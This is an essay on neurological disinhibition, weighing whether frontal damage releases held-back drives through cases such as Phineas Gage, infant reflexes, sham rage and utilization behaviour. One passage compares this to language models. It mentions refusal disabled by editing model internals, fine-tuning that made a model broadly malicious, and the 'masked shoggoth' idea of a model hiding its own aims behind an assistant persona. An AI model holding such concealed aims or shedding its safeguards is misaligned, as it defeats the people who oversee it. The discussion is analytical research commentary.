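# Disinhibition after frontal brain damage and dementia: evidence of drives held in check, and a model for refusal removal in language models?

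## What does it mean to say that brain damage releases a drive?

In neurology and psychiatry, disinhibition means socially inappropriate, impulsive or careless behaviour that is new for the person. Examples include tactless remarks, vulgar jokes, undue familiarity with strangers and sexual advances. It often follows damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. *Behavioral disinhibition in stroke* (2024) gives its frequency as 42 to 83 per cent in frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes, and 19 to 32 per cent after head injury.

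Suppose a mild, considerate man of sixty begins to swear at waiters and comment on his guests' bodies, and a scan shows that the front of his brain is shrinking. People who knew him will wonder whether the coarseness was there all along. An old and popular answer is that he had always had these urges and his frontal lobes had held them back. If that is right, his kindness was partly restraint, and so is other people's, which is an unwelcome conclusion. If it is wrong, the change is evidence about his disease rather than about urges he already had.

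"Disinhibition" is better used as a plain description of behaviour, although the word suggests the older explanation, that an inhibition has been lost. Magrath Guimet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Behavioral Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia?*, found no single accepted definition and called the term an umbrella for behaviours that may have different causes in the brain. Diagnosis depends on a comparison with the person's premorbid state, meaning how he or she behaved before the injury or illness. A man who has been rude since school is not disinhibited in this sense, and neither is a visitor to London from Latin America who greets a near stranger with a kiss, even if the greeting surprises people there.

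### The parts of the brain involved

The hindmost strip of the frontal lobes controls movement. The rest, the prefrontal cortex, has more to do with planning, choice and conduct. Its underside, above the eye sockets, is the orbitofrontal cortex. The inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the low region near the midline. A bundle of nerve fibres connects the orbitofrontal cortex to the anterior temporal lobe, the front end of the lobe at the side of the brain. This area holds much of a person's knowledge of what objects, faces and social situations mean. The amygdala, a small structure nearby, helps mark things as frightening, desirable or otherwise important. Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) destroys tissue in the frontal and anterior temporal lobes. The first changes are in conduct and personality.

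In the standard model of behavioural neurology, the orbitofrontal cortex is critical for inhibition. But *Grey and White Matter Clinico-Anatomical Correlates of Disinhibition in Neurodegenerative Disease* (2016) lists studies that link disinhibition to a much wider set of regions, including the amygdala and the temporal lobe. *Disinhibition in dementia related to reduced morphometric similarity of cognitive control network* (2024) questions whether disinhibition is a "prefrontal" syndrome. It proposes that disinhibition is worst when damage affects both the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, or cuts the connection between them. Anyone who thinks frontal regions restrain drives that arise in emotional regions such as the amygdala then has to explain why damaging those regions as well would make disinhibition worse.

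### Drives, dispositions and the glass in its packing

A drive is a standing motivation, such as hunger, sexual desire or anger, that pushes towards action without an outside request. A disposition is broader and includes any tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A man who answers politely whenever someone greets him has a disposition to do so, even if he has no desire to be greeted.

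A standard philosophical example of a disposition that fails to show, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, which does not break when struck. The glass is still fragile, but the packing blocks the process by which the blow would break it. This is suppression, in which the disposition remains but something stops its expression. Removal would mean changing the glass itself, for example by toughening it in a furnace, so that it is no longer fragile. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart until someone takes the packing off.

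A behaviour can also appear on cue without the disposition that usually produces it. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish within earshot of a man who hates the sound that styrofoam makes. When someone strikes the dish, the man hears it and tears the dish apart, so the dish breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile.

Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, reject the usual description of the packed glass. They hold that it is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply when struck. If dispositions can include such conditions, it becomes too easy to argue that brain damage releases something already there. Every patient who swears because of frontal damage was already disposed to swear if his frontal lobes failed. That is true whatever the mechanism, and it reveals nothing about his character. A claim of release must add that a motive was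 at work before the injury and that something was working against it.

### Jackson's theory of release

The neurological form of the idea goes back to the Victorian physician John Hughlings Jackson. His *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System*, which the *British Medical Journal* began to print in March 1884, treated nervous disease as evolution in reverse. He took the evolutionary part from the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought the nervous system had grown by adding new layers over old ones (Wiest, 2012, *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*). According to *An Introduction to the Life and Work of John Hughlings Jackson*, Jackson came to believe in three levels, each of which represents again what the level beneath it represents. In his account, the higher levels inhibit the lower ones, and disease undoes this arrangement by a process he called dissolution,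 in which the most highly developed functions fail first.

One injury can therefore produce both negative symptoms, which are lost functions, and positive symptoms, which are things the patient did not do before. Jackson attributed the positive symptoms to intact lower centres that higher centres no longer control. A stroke in the motor cortex can cause both kinds in the same arm, which becomes weak because the tissue that controlled it is dead, and stiff because lower reflex circuits are no longer inhibited. Jackson's reasoning is strong because dead tissue does nothing, so new activity has to come from tissue that survives.

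Other researchers extended the idea from limbs to behaviour. David Ferrier saw monkeys change their behaviour after prefrontal lesions and proposed that the prefrontal cortex inhibits behaviour. The case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who reportedly turned profane after an iron bar went through his head, seemed to confirm it. Freud used Jackson's hierarchy in his account of the mind, in which childhood wishes come under the control of later and more realistic layers. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* (2025) describes a Victorian middle-class ideal of the will mastering lust and disorder, which writers then applied to the brain. This origin does not make the theory false, but it may help explain why people so readily extended an explanation of stiff arms to lewd remarks.

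The step from the arm to antisocial behaviour is a long one. A physiologist can identify the lower centre involved in the arm's movement and study it separately, but the source of the antisocial behaviour in the Gage story "has never been made clear", according to *Deep Brain Stimulation Frequency* (2016). Wiest, who is sympathetic to Jackson, extends release to sexual and aggressive behaviour, but places the responsible lesions mostly in the medial temporal lobes, which is not where the top of Jackson's hierarchy should be. In *A Critical Review of Behavioral and Emotional Disinhibition*, Huey (2020) reviewed more than a century of the theory's use and judged it vague, inconsistent with other brain mechanisms and without enough empirical support.

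### The argument from damage to drive

Stripped down, the case for release runs as follows.

1. The behaviour appears after the damage and was absent before it.
2. Damage only takes away. It cannot put a new motive into a brain.
3. So the source of the behaviour was present before the damage.
4. So the lost part of the brain was holding it back.

The safest of these claims is usually that the behaviour is new, but even that can be uncertain. Magrath Guimet and colleagues point out that many carriers of the genes behind frontotemporal dementia have psychiatric symptoms years before they meet the criteria for bvFTD, so the period before the illness may have no clear end. Sometimes only the setting is new. *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury* (2017) gives the example of swearing, which some workplaces tolerate but a family does not.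 A man who always swore at work and now swears at his daughter's table may have lost his sense of what suits the setting.

Brain damage only removes tissue, but it is doubtful that all its other effects are losses. A deletion can create something new, as when removing "not" from a sign reading "Do not enter" leaves an instruction that nobody wrote. Damage can also add activity, because the surviving parts of the brain can change how they behave after a loss. Magrath Guimet and colleagues distinguish a "loss of brakes" from "excess gas", in which the structures that generate impulses become overactive.

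The claim that the drive was already present is ambiguous, because it could refer to a general drive or a specific urge. The man felt hunger, desire and anger before the illness, as everyone does. But the family can learn something about him from this claim only if he also had the much more specific urge to take food from strangers. A motive that did not show was not necessarily held in check, since it may have been weak or directed at something else. And if someone swears after losing a brain region, that does not prove the region's function was to prevent swearing.

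### Three accounts of one act

Each gap allows a different explanation. For example, a retired teacher with bvFTD might eat chips from a stranger's plate in a café, which he never did before he fell ill.

On the release account, other people's food had tempted the patient all his life. His frontal lobes suppressed the temptation each time, until the disease stopped them from doing so.

On the lost-guidance account, the damage took away the feelings, values or social knowledge that used to steer an ordinary appetite, so he now sees the chips only as food. Before the damage, he was as hungry in cafés as anyone else, but he knew whose plate it was and would have minded the stranger's dismay, so taking the chips never became an option he had to resist.

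On the new-disturbance account, the damage created or distorted a motivation. The patient craves food as he never did before, perhaps even right after a full lunch. His earlier self-control is irrelevant, because he had no craving this strong to control.

The accounts come apart when one looks beyond the café. If the disease released an old temptation, he should still know that the chips are not his, and his wife may remember a hand that used to hover. If he has lost guidance, he should also go wrong where nothing tempts him, for instance by wearing slippers to a funeral. If the appetite itself has changed, he should overeat at home, from his own plate, where no rule forbids it. (A defender of release can reply that he always wanted third helpings as well. This is one reason why testimony about the years before the illness matters so much.)

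Magrath Guimet and colleagues describe clinical situations that divide in a similar way. One patient stops strangers in public and asks about private matters, apparently without understanding that this is inappropriate. Another enters the women's toilet at work to see a colleague who attracts him. He agrees that he should not, but does it again, which they interpret as knowing the rule without any longer feeling anything about it. A third takes something from a shop without paying, and says that he knows it is wrong and feels guilty. Only the shoplifter seems to have failed to hold back an urge, and even he may not have wanted the thing until he saw it. Magrath Guimet and colleagues offer these interpretations as conjectures, but they cite one study, by Paholpak and colleagues, that separated violations of social norms and other people's boundaries from plain impulsivity and found that the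 two were associated with changes in different brain regions.

The lost-guidance account is very plausible for at least some patients. Ulugut, Younes and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, drew on 105 specialists to describe the form of the disease that most affects the right anterior temporal lobe. Clinicians had often recorded "disinhibition" in these patients when the problem was lost knowledge. For example, a patient might drink a bottle of soap after mistaking it for food, which is not evidence of a long-held urge to drink soap. The group now recommends the term "altered social reaction", because "disinhibition" implies a mechanism that no one has established. They also caution that no large study has yet measured what underlies the inappropriate behaviour, and that lost knowledge may be only part of the explanation.

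### Why the question arises for language models

People ask a parallel question about large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, because developers train them in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues from a vast collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author who can write many different characters. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and discouraging harmful ones, until it behaves as an assistant that refuses some requests. On the "mask" picture, this later training covers dispositions left over from pretraining without removing them. Researchers can now disable much of a model's refusal by editing its internal activity, and it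 is natural to compare this with frontal damage.

The picture has a modest version and an extravagant one. The modest version is that what a model needs to produce cruel or dangerous text survives post-training. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite work in which narrow further training made GPT-4o broadly malicious. An internal feature that strongly controlled the change also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The extravagant version is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the model has aims of its own and only playacts the assistant. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the model is a neutral engine running a simulation and the assistant is like a person inside it, with no hidden agent behind it. They say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour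 the assistant character explains. The modest version concerns dispositions, while the extravagant one concerns something much closer to drives. A model that writes out a dangerous recipe when asked has so far shown only a disposition.

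## What does the case of Phineas Gage show?

Phineas Gage is the usual first example of frontal lobe damage changing a person's character. The first-hand evidence about his character would fit on a page, and nearly all of it comes from one country doctor, who held back most of it for twenty years. In the popular version of the story, Gage was a steady and well-liked foreman who lost his self-control, and his baser drives came to control his behavior.

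### The accident and the early reports

On 13 September 1848 Gage, then 25, was leading a crew blasting rock for a railway near Cavendish, Vermont. He was packing gunpowder into a hole with a tamping iron, a pointed rod three feet seven inches long, when the iron struck a spark. The explosion drove the rod through his left cheek, behind his left eye and out of the top of his head. He spoke within minutes and rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart. Weeks of delirium, infection and stupor followed. His attendants had a coffin ready when his doctor, John Harlow, drained an abscess and Gage began to recover.

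Harlow's first report, a letter to a Boston medical journal that December, is mostly about the wound. *Phineas among the phrenologists* (Barker, 1995) finds only one observation in the letter about Gage's thinking. His memory was perfect, but he misjudged size and money, and would not have taken a thousand dollars for a few pebbles from a river bed. This misjudgment is not a sign of a released drive, and Gage was only four weeks past the injury. Harlow promised to describe Gage's "mental manifestations" another time.

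Many doctors thought the story was a hoax. Henry Bigelow, professor of surgery at Harvard, brought Gage to Boston to examine him, and in 1850 he reported an "inconsiderable disturbance of function". The historian of psychology Malcolm Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, suspects that early descriptions of this kind meant only that a patient's muscles and senses worked normally. If so, Bigelow's report is weak evidence that Gage's character was unchanged. American doctors nevertheless took it to mean that he had fully recovered. Barker found fourteen comments on the case in their journals before 1868. Eleven relied on Bigelow, and none of those mentions a mental deficit.

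The first printed account that described Gage as coarse came from phrenologists, who believed that each character trait had its own organ in the brain. In 1851 the *American Phrenological Journal* reported that Gage, once quiet and respectful, had become "gross, profane, coarse, and vulgar". According to the journal, the iron had passed through the organs of Benevolence and Veneration, which left the "animal propensities" in control. Barker thinks the information probably came from Harlow, by way of a travelling lecturer, in which case it does not independently confirm Harlow's account.

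### What Harlow described

Harlow published his own description in 1868, in *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*. It describes Gage in April 1849, seven months after the accident, when he visited Harlow and asked for his old job back. His employers refused because his mind had changed so much. Harlow wrote that the balance between Gage's "intellectual faculties and animal propensities" seemed to have been destroyed. This is a theory of what went wrong, and it is close to what the phrenologists had written. The behaviour Harlow lists is better evidence than the theory, but not all of it supports the same conclusion.

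Gage now sometimes used gross profanity, which "was not previously his custom". The swearing was new, but that doesn't show that he had been suppressing an urge to swear before the injury. Harlow mentions it together with irreverence and "but little deference for his fellows", which suggests that Gage's regard for other people had changed. A man who cares less what his hearers think has less reason to watch his language. Gage had also lost his job, the sight of one eye and some of the movement in his face, which gave him more reason to swear.

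Release is a more plausible explanation for Harlow's remark that Gage was impatient of restraint or advice "when it conflicts with his desires", because the remark involves desires and something that used to limit them. But Harlow also credited Gage with "an iron will" before the accident, and noted during the convalescence that his will was as indomitable as ever. The injury may have freed desires that had always been strong, or Gage may have stopped caring about other people's advice.

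The clearest loss is in planning. Gage devised one scheme after another and dropped each for the next, whereas a strong appetite freed from restraint would be expected to keep him pursuing the same thing. Harlow writes that Gage had been a shrewd businessman, persistent in carrying out his plans, and that "in this regard" his mind was so radically changed that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Those words, the most famous in the case, refer to the loss of his business sense and persistence, though writers usually quote them as a judgment of his morals.

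Harlow's description of Gage as a child in intellect with "the animal passions of a strong man" has done the most to encourage the idea of released drives. But Harlow does not write that the passions had grown. Gage was a strong man of 25 and presumably had such passions already, so the change may have been only in his intellect. Harlow also does not describe a theft, a fight or a sexual advance. Macmillan points out that the original sources never mention changed sexuality, and that later writers added it to make Gage resemble patients who had undergone lobotomy.

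Gage's mother said that he entertained his small nephews and nieces with invented stories of his adventures, and grew very fond of children, horses and dogs. Popular accounts rarely mention this, but it shows that he had not lost all feeling for others.

### How the story grew

Both sides in the nineteenth-century dispute over whether different parts of the brain do different things cited Gage as evidence. According to Barker, Bigelow had attended lectures in Paris by a leading opponent of the idea, while Harlow had studied under a professor who treated phrenology with respect. Opponents of phrenology cited Bigelow's account of a healthy Gage, since the iron had destroyed several supposed organs and left him rational, and phrenologists cited his swearing.

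Ferrier repeated Bigelow's version as late as 1876. After a French opponent then used the case against him, he wrote to a Harvard physiologist for the facts, received Harlow's paper, and made Gage central to his lectures on the brain. His experiments on monkeys came first, so he used Gage as a human illustration of his theory of prefrontal inhibition. In a letter Macmillan quotes, Ferrier complained of distortion by "men who have some pet theory to support".

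Macmillan counts only four primary sources: Harlow's two papers, Bigelow's, and an 1870 entry on the skull in *A Descriptive Catalogue of the Warren Anatomical Museum* by Jackson, a Boston anatomist (not the neurologist Hughlings Jackson). Harlow's summary of the change in Gage runs to fewer than 200 words. By comparing later accounts with these sources, Macmillan showed how much writers had invented. They describe Gage as a drunken, violent drifter who could not hold a job and died penniless after years in fairgrounds. Slate's *From a virtuous foreman to a sociopathic drifter* (2014) observes that each generation seems to remake Gage in its own image. The claim about drinking is old. Barker quotes a writer who mentioned Gage's "drinking habits" in 1879, though no source for this survives. The claim about jobs rests on a misreading of a report by Gage's mother. She said that he kept changing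 jobs and was never satisfied, but she was describing his last months, after epileptic seizures had begun.

Textbooks have been slow to include the evidence of Gage's recovery. The British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage* (2015) reports that the psychologist Richard Griggs examined 23 current introductory textbooks and found Gage in 21 of them. Only four mentioned his years in Chile, and only three gave details of his mental recovery. The worst error Griggs found was a claim that Gage lived for twenty years with the iron still stuck in his head.

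### The coach driver

Gage showed himself and his iron in New York and around New England, then worked at a livery stable for about eighteen months. After that he went to Chile, where by Harlow's account he spent nearly eight years looking after horses and often driving a six-horse coach. An envelope dated August 1854, apparently in Gage's own hand, suggests that he left for Chile later than Harlow believed, which would make his stay there closer to five years.

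Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena have tried to work out what the job involved. Macmillan's University of Akron page, *Psychosocial Adaptation*, describes an 1860 advertisement for the coach from Valparaíso to Santiago. The coach left at four in the morning and took thirteen hours to cover 110 miles. Before departure the driver would have had to see to the horses, load the luggage, collect fares and give change, in a country whose language Gage did not know when he arrived. Lena also found a statement by Henry Trevitt, an American doctor who lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859. Trevitt said he knew Gage well and that there was "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties".

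This is good evidence against the idea that Gage became a drifter, or that his planning was permanently as impaired as Harlow described, since a man who dropped each plan for the next could not have driven six horses to Santiago. It is weaker evidence about his manners and temper. No known description of Gage comes from anyone who rode with him, and Macmillan infers the driver's duties from the advertisement and accounts of similar work. Trevitt's remark survives only in another doctor's account, and "mental faculties" may have meant only intellect, as it perhaps did to Bigelow's readers. Harlow knew about Gage's years in Chile and still judged his mental recovery "only partial", although he describes no meeting with Gage after 1849.

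Macmillan argues in *More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident* that Gage made what he calls a social recovery. He suggests that the changes Harlow described may have lasted only three or four years, and that the fixed routine of driving a coach helped Gage relearn what he had lost. The Soviet neuropsychologist Aleksandr Luria used a similar principle with soldiers wounded in the Second World War. He gave them a highly structured setting with outside cues for each action, then trained them to direct themselves by inner speech. Macmillan also cites a woman with frontal injuries who remained uninhibited for ten years, until a companion wrote out her daily tasks in a fixed order. Two years later she could look after herself and do the shopping, though she was still childish and irritable.

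If Gage did recover, his case is hard to explain as the loss of a brake. The iron destroyed the tissue permanently, so any brake located there could not have started working again. Anyone who thinks the injury released his drives has to say that something else later restrained them. That might have been the right side of the brain, which Harlow believed had carried on alone, or Gage's work timetable. If it was the timetable, the drives were still active and should have affected his behavior on his days off, but there is no record of those days.

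The lost-guidance account explains this more easily, because someone who no longer senses what a situation calls for can relearn it as a routine without suppressing anything. Much of what Harlow saw in 1849 may also have been temporary, since Gage's brain was still healing and he had lost his looks and his livelihood. The historian Zbigniew Kotowicz blames disfigurement for much of the antisocial behaviour. Macmillan doubts this, because Gage was willing to exhibit himself in public and looks self-assured in a surviving portrait.

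### The path of the iron

Whether the right side could have taken over depends on what the iron spared. Nobody examined Gage's brain when he died in California in 1860. His family later had the body exhumed for Harlow, but by then only the skull was left, so researchers can only estimate the damage from the holes in it.

For *The Return of Phineas Gage* (1994), Damasio, Grabowski and colleagues measured and X-rayed Gage's skull, reshaped a computer model of a different skull to fit the measurements, and placed a model brain inside it. They concluded that the iron had damaged the prefrontal cortex on both sides, and they interpreted the result as a defect in rational decision-making and in the processing of emotion. That is much closer to a loss of guidance than to a release of drives normally held in check, so the best-known modern study of Gage gives little support to the release account.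 Macmillan objects that the group portrayed both the injury and the behaviour to match a selection of their own patients.

Ratiu and colleagues, in *The tale of Phineas Gage, digitally remastered* (2004), used detailed CT scans of Gage's actual skull. The hole in its base is narrower than the iron, so the skull must have hinged open as the iron went through and then closed. When they accounted for this, they found that the damage was confined to the left frontal lobe, almost exactly as Harlow had thought. Griggs found this result in only four textbooks.

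Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, used the same scans and fitted brain images from 110 right-handed men of about Gage's age into the skull. They simulated paths for the iron that were consistent with the known damage to the bone. On average, the iron destroyed about 4 per cent of the cortex and 11 per cent of the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. Again, all the direct damage was on the left. They think the earlier disagreement arose from how Gage's jaw was positioned in the reconstructions. A closed mouth forces the reconstructed path to the right, but Gage was probably speaking to his men at the time.

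It now looks more likely that only the left side of Gage's brain was damaged, which makes a good recovery easier to believe. Van Horn and colleagues also simulated 500 injuries of similar size elsewhere in the brain, and Gage's injury disrupted the brain's network no more than the average simulated one did. These estimates of the damage are probably too low, because bone fragments, bleeding and infection would have destroyed more tissue.

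The iron also cut fibres running between the left orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior temporal lobe. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues, in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, estimated that it cut links within the frontal lobe and a loop through deeper structures too. This damage is consistent with either account, because it might stop the frontal lobe from restraining emotional regions or stop emotion and social knowledge from reaching the frontal lobe. Macmillan told Jarrett (2012), in *Neuroscience still haunted by Phineas Gage*, that the lost connections might explain the first two or three years after the accident, but that later changes in them probably can't be reconstructed.

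### What the case can support

Gage's case is reasonable evidence that an injury to the front of the brain can change a man's conduct, at least for a time, while he can still walk, talk and remember. This was a new finding in 1868. The case cannot support much more than that, although Bunk's *How the 'Myth of Phineas Gage' Affects Brain Injury Survivors* argues that the whole idea of social disinhibition relies heavily on it.

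To show release in particular, we would need evidence that before 1848 Gage was tempted to swear or to defy his employers and held himself back, and that evidence is missing. In his first letter, Harlow says only that Gage was a man of "temperate habits", which could describe either a man who resisted drink or one who didn't care for it.

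## Which behaviours are plainly released when the frontal lobes fail?

The best evidence that frontal damage releases suppressed behaviour comes from a few simple behaviours that every healthy baby shows and that return after the damage. We know these behaviours were present earlier in life, whereas nobody knows whether Phineas Gage was holding anything back before his accident.

### Infant reflexes

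When someone presses a finger into a newborn's palm, the baby grips it and holds on if the finger pulls away. This reflex usually disappears by six months, around the time infants begin to use their hands deliberately. Babies also suck when something touches the roof of the mouth, and they root, turning the head and opening the mouth, when something touches the cheek. These reflexes also fade in the first year.

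In some adults with frontal damage, the infant grasp reflex returns. When a doctor strokes the patient's palm, the patient grips the doctor's hand and may be unable to let go. Futagi, Toribe and Suzuki (2012), in *The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants*, take this as a sign that the reflex was "only inhibited, and not lost" after infancy. Two other findings in their review strongly support this. Infants born without cerebral hemispheres still grasp, so the reflex does not need them. And in one adult whose reflex had returned after damage to a hemisphere, the hand responded 40 milliseconds after an electrical pulse to the nerves at the wrist. That is too fast for a signal to travel to the cortex and back, so the circuit must lie in the spinal cord, far from the damage.

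Control over automatic grasping comes mainly from frontal areas just in front of the main motor strip, including the supplementary motor area on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Their fibres mostly end on small connecting cells in the spinal cord, which adjust reflexes but don't drive the muscles directly. As these frontal areas mature, voluntary grasping replaces automatic grasping. This meets the requirements of Jackson's theory, because physiologists can identify the lower centre, which was active before the higher one matured and becomes active again when the higher one fails.

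Even the grasp reflex does not always return after frontal damage. De Renzi and Barbieri (1992), cited by Futagi and colleagues, found it in 21 of 32 patients with damage to the inner surface of a frontal lobe, but in only 8 of 30 with damage to the outer surface. A minority of patients with deep damage and an intact frontal cortex also had it. Futagi and colleagues infer that the inhibition travels down by several routes, so that losing one may not be enough to release the reflex. Time since the damage may also matter. Chapados Noreau (2014), in *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval*, tested 20 people with damage confined to the frontal cortex, on average almost eight years after their surgery or stroke, and found no grasp reflex in any of them.

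Attention can also hold the reflex back. *The grasp reflex in patients with idiopathic normal pressure hydrocephalus* reports the reflex in about half of patients with this condition, a build-up of fluid in the brain's cavities. The researchers graded the reflex by whether it appeared only when the patient was distracted, the patient could suppress it, or the patient could not control it. In the middle group, a doctor can see the patient restrain a reflex that is clearly present.

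Neurologists call the returning reflexes frontal release signs, but some of them are common in people with no known brain disease. StatPearls, a medical reference work, puts the grasp reflex at about 0.1 per cent of healthy adults aged 65 and over. *Evaluating Primitive Reflexes in Early Childhood as a Potential Biomarker* reports that 22 to 33 per cent of people over 60 have a snout reflex (the lips purse when tapped) and 28 to 60 per cent have a palmomental reflex (the chin twitches when the base of the thumb is scratched). The sucking reflex appears in just over 6 per cent of normal people aged 73 to 93. The palmomental reflex therefore means little by itself, but the grasp reflex is a fairly good sign that something is wrong.

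Several signs together are more informative than one alone. In *Frontal Release Signs and Future Decline in Research Participants With Intact Cognition*, Bojarski, Jicha and colleagues (2026) examined 672 people aged 70 or over with normal cognition and found two or more signs in 8.8 per cent. Among 201 people with mild impairment, the figure was 23.9 per cent. A quarter of the unimpaired people with two or more signs later developed dementia, compared with about one in seven of the other unimpaired people. Some apparently healthy older people who show these reflexes may therefore already be ill.

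Areas next to the motor cortex restrain the grasp reflex by acting on a circuit in the spinal cord. The orbitofrontal cortex is a separate area, above the eye sockets, so a patient's grasp reflex is not evidence about what that area does.

### Sham rage

Anger is much closer to a drive than grasping is, and the classic evidence for its release comes from cats. In 1925 the American physiologists Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton removed the cortex from anaesthetised cats. As the anaesthetic wore off, the animals lashed their tails, arched their backs, clawed and bit. Cannon and Britton called this "sham rage" because they assumed a cat without a cortex could not feel angry.

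Philip Bard, who worked with Cannon, established in 1928 how much of the brain the outbursts needed by removing more and more of it, from front to back. The cats still raged after they had lost both hemispheres and the front half of the diencephalon, the region at the core of the brain that includes the hypothalamus. When he removed the back half as well, the full display disappeared. The posterior hypothalamus therefore seemed to organise the rage. Cannon came to hold a very pure form of the release account. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts that he regarded the hypothalamus as a continuous reservoir of emotional and instinctive energy, which the cortex kept under control.

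Later experiments showed that the circuit was not a by-product of such drastic surgery. Researchers could provoke aggression in cats by electrically stimulating the posterior hypothalamus. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes how Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger traced the system from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the midbrain. Damage to the hypothalamus abolished rage evoked from the amygdala, but rage evoked from the periaqueductal grey survived damage to both the amygdala and the hypothalamus. Cats with small lesions in part of the periaqueductal grey no longer hissed or attacked when they met a dog, so ordinary feline anger apparently depends on the same circuit as sham rage.

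It is less clear that the cortex had simply been restraining this machinery. The cats flew into a rage at mild stimuli, and *Cost-benefit analysis* notes that routine handling was enough. A cat without a cortex may no longer recognise the hand as harmless, in which case it has lost some ability to judge threats as well as restraint. But the same article reports that the aggression could also be spontaneous, which is hard to explain as a misjudged threat, so some release from restraint seems the best explanation.

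The attacks were also poorly directed. A cat might claw and bite without aiming at the person holding it, most likely because the operation had removed the areas of cortex that handle vision, touch and skilled movement. The hypothalamus could still trigger an attack, but it received little information about where the target was.

That explanation has limits, because animals can do a great deal without a cortex. *Affect before diagnosis* maintains that they still orient to things, pursue goals and choose between options. It describes a class in which sixteen graduate students each watched a pair of rats and tried to identify the one that had lost its cortex at three days old. Twelve chose wrong. But a newborn rat's brain has time to reorganise, while an adult cat that has just woken from surgery has had none, so the cat's bad aim may reflect the suddenness of the loss as much as the missing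 tissue.

Cannon and Bard removed the whole cortex, which is the larger difficulty for the question about frontal lobes. Sham rage is good evidence that higher parts of the brain restrain an aggressive response in lower ones. It does not show that the frontal lobes in particular do so, let alone that a man who becomes abusive after a frontal injury had been angry for years.

### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

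The French neurologist François Lhermitte described a more elaborate behaviour in 1983. He touched patients' hands with everyday objects and gave no instructions. Most healthy people would ask what he wanted. Some patients with frontal damage took the objects and used them. For example, a patient with a carafe and a glass poured water and drank it. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour. Patients might also copy the examiner's gestures unasked, which he called imitation behaviour.

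Lhermitte then followed two patients into everyday settings, including a lecture room, a garden and a gift shop. According to *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986), they behaved as though they had been ordered to respond to each place. When he described his home as a museum, they looked over the furniture and commented on the pictures. Other neurologists reported similar cases. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) mentions a former teacher who began to teach the doctors when he found himself in a lecture room with a board and pens.

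Lhermitte explained all this as release. The parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, help people reach for and handle things, and he thought the damaged frontal lobes no longer inhibited them. The released behaviour does not always meet a need. Thirst might explain the water, but a patient in *Sense of agency in health and disease* puts on a pair of spectacles that happens to be lying there, then puts a second pair on top of the first. The sight of spectacles seems to set off the routine of putting them on.

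*The origins of utilisation behaviour* (Shallice, Burgess and colleagues, 1989) supports that reading. The researchers suspected that Lhermitte's method prompted patients to use the objects, so they left things lying about while their patient worked on other tasks. He still used them, most often in the short gaps between tasks, and more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands. In their model, familiar objects activate learned routines, which compete for control of action. A supervisory system in the frontal lobes normally favours the routine that suits the person's purpose. When that system fails, the routine for the nearest object takes control unless another task is already using the hands.

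Healthy people appear to hold such routines back. In *Automatic inhibition of habitual response associated with a non-target object*, Vainio (2020) asked volunteers to respond quickly to an arrow with their left or right hand, while an irrelevant object with a handle appeared at about the same time. They were slower and made more mistakes when the handle suited the hand they had to use. Vainio attributes this to the brain briefly inhibiting the grasp that the handle prompts, which hinders that hand. If so, damage could release the routine by removing this inhibition.

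Loss of restraint is one of at least three proposed explanations. Iaccarino and colleagues also describe a model by Chris Frith and others in which patients lack a clear representation of their own goals, and so have no basis for rejecting an unsuitable action. This is closer to a loss of guidance than a loss of restraint. A third, social explanation is that the patient wrongly concludes that the examiner wants him to use the object. Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues, in *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, compared the explanations in 32 patients with bvFTD. Thirteen imitated the examiner, and they tended to do badly both on tests of mental control and on a test of understanding other people's intentions and feelings. Only five showed utilization behaviour, too few to reveal a cause. Four of those five stopped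 when the examiner told them to, which would be surprising if they were acting on a powerful urge.

Utilization behaviour is also less closely linked to the frontal lobes than Lhermitte supposed. When Chapados Noreau placed objects in front of her participants, she counted one case among 20 patients with frontal damage, one among 16 with temporal lobe damage and one among 20 healthy people, a woman who wiped a laptop screen with a tissue. In the best-known cases, the damage usually extended into deeper structures such as the caudate nucleus, which helps select actions. Recovery may explain some of the difference between her results and earlier ones, since many of the earlier examiners saw their patients soon after the injury. But damage limited to the frontal cortex does not seem to be enough to produce lasting utilization behaviour.

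Patients' own explanations are also weak evidence that a desire came before the action. Someone with utilization behaviour accepts the action as his own and will often say that he wanted to do it, rather than complain that his hand is out of control. He may supply the wish afterwards to make sense of what his hands have done. A disinhibited patient who says "I felt like it" may be right, but he could also be explaining the action after the fact.

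### Reflexes, habits and desires

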